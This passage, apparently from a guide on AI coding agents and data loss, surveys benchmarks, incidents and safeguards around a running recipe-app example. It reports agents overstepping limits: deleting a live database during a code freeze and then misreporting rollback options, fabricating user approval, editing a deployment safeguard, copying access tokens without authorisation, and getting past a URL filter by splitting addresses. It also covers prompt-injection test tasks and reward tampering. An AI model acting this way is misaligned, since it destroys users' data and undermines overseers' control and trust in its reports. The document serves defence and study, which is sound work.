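The highest rates come from a university benchmark. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated project folders with source code, settings files and a Git history, and in some tasks a working database. Each task contains a hazard of one of these kinds:

- **Planted instructions (289 tasks).** The request is harmless, but a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions.
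- **Dangerous shortcuts (186 tasks).** Nobody is attacking, and the agent can do the job in a safe way or a risky one. The researchers' examples include resetting an entire database where a targeted migration would do.
- **Warnings in the project (241 tasks).** The request sounds reasonable, but a README file, a comment or a setting shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

An accident with the recipe app would most likely involve a shortcut or a missed warning. For example, the developer might ask the agent to clear out old test data, and the agent might miss a note in the settings file saying that the published app uses the same database.

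A program scores each run by comparing the agent's commands with a list of harmful patterns for that task and checking the recorded changes against general rules on harms such as destroyed files, leaked data and unauthorised access. A language model then looks for harm that these checks miss, such as several harmless steps that add up to a harmful one. The model can add violations but can't cancel any that the program found. Recommending an unsafe action can also count as a violation, even if the agent doesn't carry it out.

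| Model | All tasks | Planted instructions | Dangerous shortcuts | Warnings in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate of the 13 models and DeepSeek-R1 the highest. These rates exclude runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused although a safe way existed. Across all 716 tasks, Opus 4.6 finished safely in 31.0%, refused for good reason in 7.7%, failed or refused unnecessarily in 14.5%, and committed a violation in about 47%. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, it recognised the danger only after doing the damage.

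The models did almost as badly without an attacker as with one. Their combined rate of harmful runs was 68.3% on the shortcut tasks, 70.1% on tasks with planted instructions and 82.5% on tasks with warnings. Nearly half of all harmful runs came from misunderstanding the task, and about a quarter from following planted instructions. In one shortcut task, the agent had to free disk space on a build server. It could move the files safely or use a quicker clean-up that also deleted a cache other jobs relied on. Refusing the task would have been wrong, so a test of whether models refuse bad requests couldn't have measured this failure.

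The 54.7% figure covers eight categories of task, including leaked information, weakened permissions and tampering with code. Only one category covers the destruction of databases, records and user content, so the figure is not a rate of data loss. The strongest models in the study are now several versions old. Hu and colleagues ran the models in their own simple agent program. On a sample of 100 tasks, the average was 70.5% with that program and about 68% with two others, so the choice among the three mattered little. None of the three was Claude Code or Codex, whose permission prompts might have stopped some of the commands.

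### Why the rates differ

Rates are much higher in tests that put a trap in every task than in samples of ordinary work. In OpenAI's tests with traps, Sol overwrote planted changes in about 17% of runs and tried to get around barriers in 64%. OpenAI's replay of everyday work gave a rate of 0.135% for the same model. Both sets of results come from OpenAI, so leniency toward its own models probably doesn't explain the difference.

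Both kinds of number can be correct. Suppose an agent falls into 55% of the traps it meets, and one ordinary task in 400 contains a trap. It would then cause harm in about 0.14% of all its tasks, close to Sol's rate in the September replay. The one in 400 is an invented figure, chosen to produce this match, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

The threshold for counting something as harm matters nearly as much. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.135% of Sol's tasks at severity 3 or above, and another 19.46% at severity 1 or 2. Many of the lower-severity flags are for overstated confidence or claims of success, which SABER doesn't count. But SABER does count an unsafe command even if the user would hardly have minded. The replays also cover only a single turn of each conversation, whereas SABER covers the whole task, so the agent has more opportunities to go wrong.

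The age of the models explains less, since Sol is newer than every model tested in SABER and still bypassed most of the barriers in OpenAI's test.

How often an agent is likely to destroy data in the recipe app depends on the task. Rewording a page never touches the database, so the low rates from the replays are a reasonable guide for such work, and perhaps even too high. Tasks that change the schema always involve a trap, because the settings file contains the address of a live database that looks like a development one. For those tasks, a better guide is the results of tests with traps, such as SABER or UnderSpecBench, in which agents with vague instructions overstepped in more than half of the runs in which they acted.

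### A small rate over 1,000 tasks

A developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day reaches 1,000 in ten working weeks. If *p* is the probability of a harmful action in one task, the probability of getting through a task without one is 1 − *p*. The probability of getting through 1,000 tasks is (1 − *p*)^1000, so the probability of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − *p*)^1000.

| Rate per task | Where it comes from | Expected number in 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least one |
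|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063% | GPT-6 Astra, September replay | 0.6 | 47% |
| 0.135% | GPT-5.6 Sol, September replay | 1.3 | 74% |
| 0.251% | GPT-5.6 Sol, longest bar in July | 2.5 | 92% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the developer has a nearly even chance of seeing at least one action they would strongly object to in ten weeks. Most such actions would not be deletions. If one in ten were, Astra's deletion rate would be 0.0063% per task, and the chance of at least one deletion over 1,000 tasks would be about 6%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but a 6% chance in ten weeks would be a high risk for a database without a backup.

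The formula doesn't account for differences in risk between tasks or for the effect of one task's outcome on the next. A project with one live database and its password in `.env` is at risk in every task that touches the schema, while one with separate databases and restricted passwords may be at almost no risk.

Suppose one developer in ten carries all the risk. To keep the average at 0.063% per task, those developers must have a rate of 0.63% and the rest a rate of zero. Over 1,000 tasks, nearly everyone in the risky tenth would have at least one incident, which is about 10% of all developers rather than 47%. An average rate therefore overstates how many developers will have an incident and badly understates the danger to those with a setup like the recipe app's.

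Developers' reactions also change the risk. After a first near miss, most developers would change the password or start reading the agent's commands, which lowers the risk of a second. But a developer who has seen 900 tasks finish without trouble may stop checking, which raises the risk.

### Counts of reported incidents

Incident counts come from actual use rather than simulations. Cyera, a data security company, has counted 188 cases, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has counted 698. Neither number is a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. The 698 cases would be 0.007% of 10 million tasks, or 0.00007% of a billion. For the same reason, a rising count may only mean that more people use agents or that more of them post about incidents.

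Selection biases the counts in both directions. Dramatic cases such as the PocketOS deletion are hard to miss, but many real losses never become public. A small developer without saved sessions like those Wisp searched might blame the hosting company for a loss, and firms with paying customers have reasons to keep quiet. Counts from firms that sell protection may be too high, since those firms have reasons to find many cases.

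Duplicates are hard to avoid in counts based on news and social media. Accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagree on the date, so anyone who matches reports by date could count it several times. Issue 27063 in Claude Code's tracker could be mistaken for two accidents, because the two companies that retold it emphasise different details.

Anyone counting incidents also has to decide which ones an agent caused. Some developers who lost databases through Prisma's shadow-database option didn't mention an agent, and in the Antigravity case with 800,000 records, the developer's own repair apparently removed the tables. Including or excluding such cases could noticeably change a total of 188.

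A carefully checked count of incidents still gives a minimum, because each confirmed case did happen. The details of the cases are more useful than the total. For example, several separate reports of Prisma emptying a live database that it was using as a shadow database are enough for a developer to know which command to block, however often this happens.

### Schema migrations on populated data

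None of these tests has a published result for changing the schema of a database that already holds people's data, which is the task that puts the recipe app most at risk.

| Test | Stored data in the test | Schema migrations | Would the scoring notice an emptied column? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's overwrite test | Planted user changes and data | No separate result | Only if the column held the planted data |
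| OpenAI's replays | Reconstructed projects with simulated outside systems | Probably some among the 54,218 tasks, without a separate result | Only if the simulation showed the loss and the monitor flagged it |
| OpenAI's workplace tests | Items in office applications | None described | No |
| SABER | A working database in some tasks | Choosing between a reset and a migration is one of the researchers' examples | Only if the task's rules or the judging model looked for it |

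SABER comes closest, since an agent that resets a populated database there would normally incur a violation. But an agent that chose to migrate the database, dropping `full_name` and adding an empty `display_name`, might pass as safe. Hu and colleagues report rates by category of harm, not by type of database change, so their results can't show how often agents lose data while trying to migrate it.

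## What training and written instructions change

Companies that build models can train them to be more careful with other people's data, and developers can write rules for the agents they use. Both approaches have reduced harmful actions in tests, but agents have also destroyed data in violation of explicit written instructions.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found changes the user had made during the task. For example, an agent that finds a file no longer matches what it wrote may run `git reset --hard` to return to a known state, which discards the user's edits.

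OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained the model not to revert users' edits. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. While the agent worked, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's own. The agent earned a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex's command-line program telling the model to settle conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

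An agent that learns this well will treat an unexpected change as somebody's work and not as an error. It should treat the contents of a database the same way, but the lesson may not carry over. The agent comes across a changed file while it works, whereas the app's 85,000 recipes were there before the session began, and the agent never sees them unless it runs a query. Reverting a file is also easy to recognise as undoing something, while Prisma can wipe a database during what looks like a comparison.

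The reward covered only the user's edits. An agent that left those edits alone but emptied a database could presumably still have earned it. OpenAI does not say whether any of the training tasks included a database with rows in it. In a training task closer to migrating real user data, simulated users would add recipes while the agent changes the schema. The agent would earn the reward only if the new schema works, every recipe is kept and deleted accounts stay deleted.

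With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI stopped relying on extra prompts urging caution and trained the models to avoid overwriting data without those prompts. The aim was more autonomy, since an agent told to be cautious stops more often to ask. OpenAI also treats needless questions as a fault, and has a test for agents that ask permission when the task is clear and no policy requires them to ask.

Caution learned in training works even in agent programs that lack OpenAI's prompt, but developers cannot read or edit it. It may also be slightly weaker than the caution the prompt provided, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored a little below GPT-5.5 at leaving users' changes alone.

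### Overeager agents and permissive readings

OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in its coding agents to a mix of overeagerness to finish and a tendency to treat any action as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously forbidden it. In one case, a user asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When a job could not read its files, Sol searched hidden stores of login details, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had neither authorised nor forbidden any of this.

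OpenAI suspects persistence is part of the cause. Sol keeps trying longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings, and the effect can be stronger when the system prompt stresses persistence. A developer who writes "don't stop until it works" in a project's instructions may therefore make a database reset more likely. Persistence is a weaker explanation for honest mistakes like the one Wisp's agent made.

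If the diagnosis is right, a list of forbidden commands is a weak safeguard, because an agent may treat any command not on the list as permitted. An agent told not to run `prisma migrate reset` could still run `prisma db push --force-reset`, which also empties the database. A list of the databases an agent may wipe avoids this problem because it applies to every command.

OpenAI reports changes throughout GPT-6 Astra's training, from the mix of pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It trained the model on a large and varied set of examples of how to apply the Model Spec, its published principles for model behaviour. Some of the training covered what common sense means for an agent. OpenAI also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they came up in other tasks, and trained the model to follow a written policy on when to get the user's approval.

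OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed, so readers cannot tell from Astra's better scores which changes worked. Some of the caution seems to carry over to new situations. In a test OpenAI built after training finished, a second model, acting as a safety reviewer, had just blocked the agent's command. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

Astra still reads some requests too permissively. In the replays of employees' sessions, a user asked it to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch. The user had said nothing about weakening the safeguard, yet Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again.

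### Anthropic's account of reckless actions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model that also powers Fable 5, reports that Mythos 5 took destructive actions more often than Opus 4.8. For this test, Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions in which a model did damage, cut each one off just before the damage, and had other models continue from there. Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to reach further, for example by modifying shared databases instead of local code.

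The model sometimes acted on permission that nobody had given. Pilot users reported rare cases in which it hallucinated their approval for something risky. In one monitored session, it fabricated a user message confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another, an agent cited its supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although a person had told the agents not to.

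After the Claude 4 models, Anthropic knew that it had to improve its safety training but did not know what was causing the failures. It has since changed its training data, rewards and environments, which are practice tasks together with their files, tools and grading. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies defective environments as a disproportionately large cause of misbehaviour, especially those where a model can cheat or must cheat to succeed. Such defects could affect how models treat stored data. For example, if a practice task asks for a fix to a crashing page and the grader checks only whether the page loads, a model can earn full marks by resetting the database.

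To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off system it was meant to stay in), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. In the cybersecurity simulations, Anthropic's public models and the same model before this training didn't misbehave as much. This is good evidence that bad environments can make a model reckless, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's recklessness comes from them.

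In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, for faults ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repair. The process still missed some faults, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Even so, Mythos 5, released in June, was more destructive than Opus 4.8, though some of its training may have taken place before the repairs.

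In September, Anthropic published an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which its models had attacked real systems. One fault it identified was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet. An agent that has decided the recipe app's accounts are test data could explain away thousands of Gmail addresses in the same way.

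Anthropic searched its models and training data for the root cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the next version, reports that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier models. In rare cases it still worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

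### Evidence from inside the model

The summary of the Mythos 5 card says the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them, but the detailed findings limit this to some cases. The evidence comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, which Anthropic translates into short descriptions with a tool called a natural language autoencoder.

In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch a page. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable. It then split the page's address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The tool's description of the activations at that point was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

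Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is reasoning about the idea or acting on it. A model writing code to get past a filter might represent "getting past a filter" because that is what the code does. The researchers also chose transcripts that other detectors had flagged, so the examples are weak evidence of how common this is. This example concerns a network rule, and the same may not hold when an agent drops a table.

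The remedy depends on whether the agent knows it is breaking a rule. If it knows and carries on, a clearer rule may not help much. Wisp's agent, however, called its command read-only, and it might have stopped if its instructions had said that `migrate diff` empties the shadow database. The experiments in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which changed the model's activations directly, also pointed more to carelessness than to defiance.

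### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems, and the agent had explicit instructions not to go ahead without human approval. According to Fortune, the agent deleted the live database during the freeze. The data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

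When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, had panicked when queries came back empty and had violated its instructions. It added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, which was false, or at least badly misleading, because he then recovered the data manually. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what the recovery options were, and he later told Fortune that relying on the agent's account had been a mistake.

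Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Masad announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and, in direct response to the complaints about the freeze, a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Replit was still building this mode, so Lemkin had apparently had to impose the freeze through instructions, while the agent could still run commands.

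This case has better support than most because the company confirmed the deletion. It shows that an agent can break a clear written instruction, but one case cannot show how often this happens, and the model is well over a year old. It is also unclear why the agent broke the instruction. It may have lost track of the freeze, or it may not have realised that its command would reach production. The remark about panicking is no better evidence than PocketOS's "confession".

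### Measured effects of written rules

The agents in Per_Swede's boating app and SAM's project also broke written rules, but such cases come to light only because the rules failed. Experiments that run the same task with and without a rule give a fairer picture, and OpenAI reports three for GPT-6 Astra:

| What the prompt added | What the testers counted | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
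| An explicit statement that the internet was out of bounds | Out-of-scope attacks in a simulated security challenge | 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) |
| An explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause | Runs with falsified data labels | 17 of 10,000 (0.17%) | 0 of 20,000 |
| A policy on when to ask for approval | Data sent where it should not go, in office applications | 4.3% | 4.5% |

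The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the security challenge. Adding one explicit boundary to the instructions removed nearly all of the violations, which is encouraging. The remaining rate would still be about one violation in every 250 such situations, which is high for a database without a backup.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the labelling task. Giving the reason for a rule seems to have helped in that task, but the model often wrote that it suspected a test, and Apollo does not consider the low rates strong evidence.

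The approval policy sharply reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but made no real difference to where Astra sent data. OpenAI's examples of actions the policy covers are purchases and certain messages. A rule requiring an agent to ask first may do little to prevent harms the rule does not mention.

Anthropic found a similar effect with tasks that the model could not complete as intended, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. Some models invented the email and sent it. They did this less often when the system prompt discouraged it, but Mythos 5 still did it somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 under every prompt.

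An instruction to "ask first" also needs to cover what the agent should do when nobody answers. In the security challenge, Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

None of these experiments involved a migration, and all of them included the rule in the prompt. A rule in a project file such as `AGENTS.md` also reaches the model as text, but the model may have to apply it while handling dozens of other rules and a long session's worth of code and error messages. The percentages are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well an instruction file works.

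### An instruction about release stage

Suppose the recipe app's developer writes this in the instruction file:

```
This is pre-release, break anything.
```

The developer means the code, but the sentence also permits dropping tables. A more useful version separates the code from the data:

```
RELEASE STAGE AND STORED DATA (last checked 5 December 2026)

Code: Change or remove any function, route or file layout.
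Do not keep old names working.

10,000 people use this app, and most have no other copy of their recipes. Agents must keep every row and uploaded file unless the task names what to delete. New versions must upgrade databases and backups from version 0.3 or later without losing anything.

Deleted accounts should stay hidden and keep their deletion dates, and the deletion job should keep working. The agent should count rows instead of printing names, email addresses or private notes.

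You may wipe the "upgrade_test" and "scratch" databases on localhost. Do not reset, empty or force a push to any other database, whatever its name, or use it as a shadow database.

If a task seems to need an exception, stop and ask. An automated
message is not approval. If nobody answers, leave the data as it is.
```

The longer version sets stricter rules for rows and keeps the same loose rules for code. It also saves work by specifying which old data the agent can ignore.

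| Situation | "Break anything" | The longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `body` to `instructions` | A reset would comply | Rename the column, update the code and add no alias |
| Two accounts share an email address, so a new rule fails | Deleting one account would comply | Keep both people's recipes, or ask |
| Move account details to a new table | Leaving out `deleted_at` would comply | Copy the deletion dates |
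| Try out a risky migration | Any database will do | Use `scratch` |
| A backup from version 0.2 turns up | No guidance | No need to support it |

If the app had an Android version, the first paragraph would need an exception for the server routes that older phones still call.

Most of the statement consists of orders because, unlike descriptions, they don't become false when circumstances change. Anthropic advises people who test its models to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In the tests that went wrong, descriptions like the second were false and may have led the models to doubt whether the systems they saw were real. "This database contains only test data" carries the same risk once the first user signs up, so "Do not wipe this database" is safer.

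Extra Codeowners, the unreleased GitHub service with a command for adopting early databases, already publishes a compatibility statement for its planned version 0.1.0. The statement lists no earlier supported releases, but it specifies what happens to existing rows from unreleased builds. Permanently failed jobs return to the queue with their attempt count reset to zero. Old delivery records keep the service's earlier rule for recognising duplicates. Operators must take a backup first, and once the schema has changed, they can go back only by restoring that backup.

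These notes are for the people who run the service, so they are longer and more technical than an agent's instructions need to be. They do not name databases that an agent may wipe or set rules for personal data. They do include a good safeguard against outdated instructions, which is that any release that changes the latest schema must update the notes in the same pull request, so a reviewer sees both together. The recipe app's developer could require the same when the oldest supported version or the list of disposable databases changes.

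The laptop prototype needs only a few lines:

```
Only the developer uses this app. You may wipe "recipes_dev" on
localhost, and "npm run seed" refills it. Do not write data migrations.
Before wiping, check that every email address ends in example.com.
If one does not, stop and ask.
```

The check in the last two lines matters because the developer will probably forget to update the file when a friend signs up. The sample-data script uses only `example.com` addresses, so the friend's address would make the agent stop before deleting the account.

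## Database tools and permissions that prevent data loss

Passwords, database permissions and migration tools can protect the recipe app even when the agent ignores its written rules, because they can make a destructive command fail. Crane came to the same view after the loss at PocketOS, calling system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" (Ticong, 2026, *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*). He wanted limits built into the hosting company's API, its access tokens and the code that carries out destructive requests.

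### Credentials and separate databases

An agent can't run commands on a database it can't log in to. For the recipe app, the developer can create a second database for development and put its connection string in `.env`. The live database's connection string belongs only in the hosting company's settings, where the published app reads it. If the agent then runs `prisma migrate reset` on the laptop, it erases only sample recipes.

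The developer also has to change the live password, because the old one may survive in saved transcripts and spare copies of the project. Wisp's agent got its production credentials from a spare copy. An agent can also get access by running the hosting company's command-line tool, which often stays logged in. In version 7.9, Prisma stopped other accounts on the same computer from reading the file with its hosting login, but an agent normally runs under the developer's own account and can still read it. Short-lived credentials work better. Prisma (2026) lets an automated deployment on GitHub obtain a token that expires after 30 minutes, so there is no permanent password for an agent to find.

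Small projects often lack this separation because nobody planned for users, or because their app-building service provides only one database. Replit made the separation standard after its agent deleted Lemkin's live data. This default is most useful to developers who would never have set up a second database themselves.

Developers can now create a second, temporary database in seconds with Prisma's `npx create-db` command, which doesn't require an account. The database is deleted after 24 hours unless somebody claims it. Prisma's hosting service also gives each Git branch a preview copy of the app with its own database. In July, Prisma (2026) began deleting previews after 48 hours without new code, unless the developer pins them. That is sensible for experiments, but a tester who enters family recipes in a preview on Friday could find them gone on Monday.

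Even with separate databases, users can lose data if the developer deploys a bad migration or an agent finds a live credential elsewhere.

### What the database role permits

A role is an account inside the database with its own permissions. Mashraki recommends that apps, engineers and agents have no standing permission to change the schema, and that a single deployment account runs approved migrations. In PostgreSQL, the recipe app's own role could look like this:

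```sql
CREATE ROLE recipes_web LOGIN PASSWORD 'PASSWORD';
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
  ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO recipes_web;
GRANT USAGE ON ALL SEQUENCES IN SCHEMA public TO recipes_web;
```

This role can read and change rows, but it can't drop tables or columns because it doesn't own them. It also can't run `TRUNCATE`, which needs a separate permission. A reset, a forced push that drops something and a shadow-database wipe would all fail with a permission error. The limits apply to every command run under this role, whoever runs it, so they cover cases that a list of forbidden commands would miss.

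The app still has to delete rows when a user closes an account, so `recipes_web` can run `DELETE FROM users`. With a cascading foreign key, that removes the recipes too. An agent investigating a bug needs much less:

```sql
CREATE ROLE recipes_agent LOGIN PASSWORD 'PASSWORD';
GRANT SELECT (id, deleted_at) ON users TO recipes_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, user_id, servings) ON recipes TO recipes_agent;
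```

With this role, the agent can count accounts and find recipes without an owner, but it can't change anything or read names or private notes.

Database roles would not have protected PocketOS's data, because its agent deleted the storage underneath the database through the hosting company. SQLite has no roles. An agent that gets a permission error may also look for a password with more privileges, so the database owner's password should be stored where the agent can't read it.

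Some developers restrict the agent program instead. *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* describes a profile that blocks `psql` and two other database programs. Mashraki objects that nobody can block every tool that can open a connection, and a short script would get past this list. The Codex guide also connects the agent to a Prisma server that included a ready-made tool for resetting the database. Prisma removed that tool in version 7.9.

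### What Prisma refuses

Prisma has removed its most dangerous behaviour in stages. Before version 6.5, if a command could not apply a migration cleanly, it offered to reset the database. Prisma decided this prompt was a mistake, even though its default answer was "no", and replaced it with an error but kept the separate reset command.

Since version 6.15, released on 27 August 2025, Prisma has checked whether a coding agent is running it. At first Prisma named six agents it could recognise, including Claude Code and Cursor. If one of them tries to force a database reset, the command stops. The agent then has to explain the action, warn that it destroys all data, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for consent. According to Prisma, the agent records the consent in an environment variable and runs the command again.

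The agent sets this variable itself, so one that acts on approval nobody gave, as Mythos 5 occasionally did, could set it without asking. Even if the agent asks, the recipe app's developer might answer "development" in good faith, because that was the database's original purpose.

The check also had gaps. For nearly eleven months, an agent could run `prisma db push --accept-data-loss` without triggering it. Version 7.9 fixed this in July 2026 and extended detection to many more agents, including Google's Antigravity. On 28 August, a month after a developer lost 22 tables because the shadow database's address pointed at the real database, Prisma announced that version 7 would stop in that situation. Prisma acknowledged that `migrate diff` had until then wiped the schema in such a setup and "reported nothing". The new check presumably wouldn't help if the address belonged to a different live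 database, such as another project's.

Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database. It plans a migration without connecting to a database, by comparing two versions of the contract, a file that describes the schema. Three more safeguards apply when the migration runs or the developer reviews it.

Prisma uses a marker in the database to record which version of the contract the database matches. Each migration names its starting version, and Prisma refuses to run it on a database at any other version. Madden lists a wrong connection string among the mistakes this check stops, but it does so only if the development and live databases are at different versions. If both have had the latest migration, the check allows the next one to run on either.

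Prisma also checks most steps before and after running them. For the `servings` column, it would first confirm that no such column exists, then add it, then confirm that it exists with the right type. According to Prisma's *How migrations work*, the tool also compares the whole database with the contract before it updates the marker. The botched rename would pass these structural checks because `full_name` is gone and `display_name` exists, as the contract requires. Checks on copied or filled-in values can be weak too. The example in Prisma's *Editing a migration* fills a new name column with "Anonymous" and then checks only that no row is still empty, so it would pass even if every user ended up with that name.

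A developer can add a better check to the end of the migration:

```sql
SELECT count(display_name) >= 9900 FROM users;
```

After the botched rename, the count is 0, so the check fails. On PostgreSQL, Prisma runs all pending migrations in one transaction, so the failure would undo the whole change and restore the dropped column.

The third safeguard is to label every step as additive, widening, data or destructive. Prisma prompts the user about destructive changes when it plans a migration, but `prisma db migrate` later runs them without a prompt. Anyone who writes raw SQL also chooses its label, so an agent could label a step that deletes duplicate accounts "data", and Prisma would print no data-loss warning.

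Prisma 8's `db update` command, intended for quick development work, changes a database directly to match the contract. If nobody is there to answer a prompt, it refuses destructive changes and lists them. The `-y` flag accepts everything on that list. Madden argues that this is safer than the old flags because emptying the database would require emptying the contract first, which a reviewer would see. On a one-person project, though, an agent could edit the contract and run the command within a minute, before anyone reviews the change.

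Prisma 8 can also reject a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` condition. The rule would allow `WHERE id > 0`, which deletes just as much, and it covers only queries that go through Prisma.

These descriptions come from the vendor. Madden gives no results from agents trying the same tasks on the old and new versions, which would be a fairly easy experiment. The design does make several of the known accidents impossible by removing the commands that caused them, but a project that uses versions 7 and 8 side by side during an upgrade still has those commands.

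Version 8 is also new. In *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?*, Madden (2026) expected the final release within four to eight weeks of 9 September, but version 8 was still a release candidate in mid-November. An earlier candidate changed how Prisma names tables, and Prisma had to add an error to stop the planner from dropping affected tables and creating empty ones. Madden acknowledges that "Our priorities will be biased toward our financial incentives". Prisma sells database and app hosting but gives away its ORM, the tool that includes migrations.

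### Computed plans and the renamed column

Mashraki, whose company makes a schema tool called Atlas, argues that a model shouldn't write migrations. The project's files record how the schema developed but not what the live database looks like now, so a model that writes the SQL itself has to guess. Mashraki proposes that the agent edit only the file that describes the desired schema and that Atlas compute the migration.

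In one of Mashraki's examples, an agent follows the specification and adds an order status to the middle of a list in MySQL, another database program. MySQL then has to copy a 600 GB table, which fills the 1 TB disk, and the server stops accepting writes. Adding the status at the end of the list would have been instant. The example causes an outage rather than lost rows, but it shows that the safety of an ordinary-looking change can depend on facts outside the project's files.

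Atlas computes much of the migration plan from files by replaying the project's migrations on a scratch database and comparing the result with the schema file. Just before the migration runs, Atlas checks the live database for drift and can test conditions on its rows, such as whether any two accounts share an email address. If a condition fails, the migration doesn't run. People or agents still write the queries that copy data, so computing the plan wouldn't have prevented the `JOIN` that omitted 200 starter recipes.

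The rename from `full_name` to `display_name` exposes a different limit, because two schemas alone can't show whether the developer meant to rename the column or replace it. Atlas (2024) acknowledges this about its own tool, and PlanetScale's *Handling table and column renames* adds that guessing from how similar the columns look wouldn't always be right. In older versions of Prisma, renaming a field drops the old column and its data unless somebody edits the SQL, according to Prisma's *Customizing migrations*. An early version of Prisma 8 did the same in July 2026, though Prisma's *Generating a migration* said it warned of data loss.

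Atlas used to prompt the user to confirm whether a change was a rename. An agent running without an interactive prompt couldn't answer, and Atlas' *Declarative Schema Renames* says the tool then dropped the old column and created a new one, losing the data. A model writing the migration itself could have kept the data with a plain `RENAME COLUMN`, because it had the developer's request and the purpose of the change in its context.

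Both tools now let the agent state the intent. Atlas reads a `renamed_from` note in the schema file, and Prisma 8 takes it as part of the command:

```
npx prisma migration plan --name rename_full_name \
  --rename User.full_name:User.display_name
```

If the agent leaves this out and can't answer a prompt, the current edition of Prisma's *Generating a migration* says that planning fails with a list of the flags that would answer it, including `--delete`. Madden criticised older tools for error messages that showed how to bypass the check, and this message does so too. It is still an improvement, because the agent has to name the column it will delete instead of accepting any loss with `--force`.

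Treating a removed column and a new one as a rename can also do harm. Suppose the agent removes `private_notes` and adds a public `tips` column. If it calls this a rename, everyone's private notes will carry over into `tips`, and the app will publish them.

For the recipe app, it works best if the agent states what the change means and the tool writes the SQL and flags anything destructive. The developer then checks that the names are still there.

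### What review catches

Automatic review helps only if it can stop the change. Many of Atlas's checks merely warn by default, and Mashraki writes that "agents route around advice". These settings turn two kinds of warning into errors:

```
lint {
  destructive { error = true }
  data_depend { error = true }
}
```

The `destructive` setting blocks changes that drop tables or columns. A second setting covers changes whose success depends on the stored rows, such as adding a rule that allows only one account per email address. This check flags the risk from the SQL alone, without needing to inspect the live table for duplicates.

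When developers want to remove a column, Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* recommends removing every use of it from the code, renaming it to mark it as obsolete, and waiting hours or weeks before dropping it. Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* shows how to allow drops only for names that start with `drop_`. The developer could rename `private_notes` to `drop_private_notes` and wait a month. If the feature returns in that time, the developer can recover every note by renaming the column back. But an agent could rename and drop the column in one afternoon, so somebody has to check how long ago the column was renamed before allowing the drop.

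A person reading the SQL would probably notice `DROP COLUMN full_name` in what was supposed to be a rename. The faulty `JOIN` is much harder to spot, because a table rebuild always includes a `DROP TABLE` and the missing `LEFT` matters only if some recipes have no owner.

*Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations* proposes having a small AI model review each migration against written rules. Five AI reviewers missed the cascade in SAM's migration, so such a review is weak protection by itself. The rules can also be wrong. One requires a default value for every column added to an existing table, so a reviewer enforcing it would reject a `contains_nuts` column that leaves old recipes blank and accept one that marks all 85,000 recipes as nut-free.

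### Rehearsal on a copy

Running the migration on a recent copy of the live database reveals problems that depend on the rows. The developer makes the copy in a separate terminal, so the agent never receives the live address:

```sh
pg_dump --no-owner --no-privileges "$LIVE_URL" > live.sql
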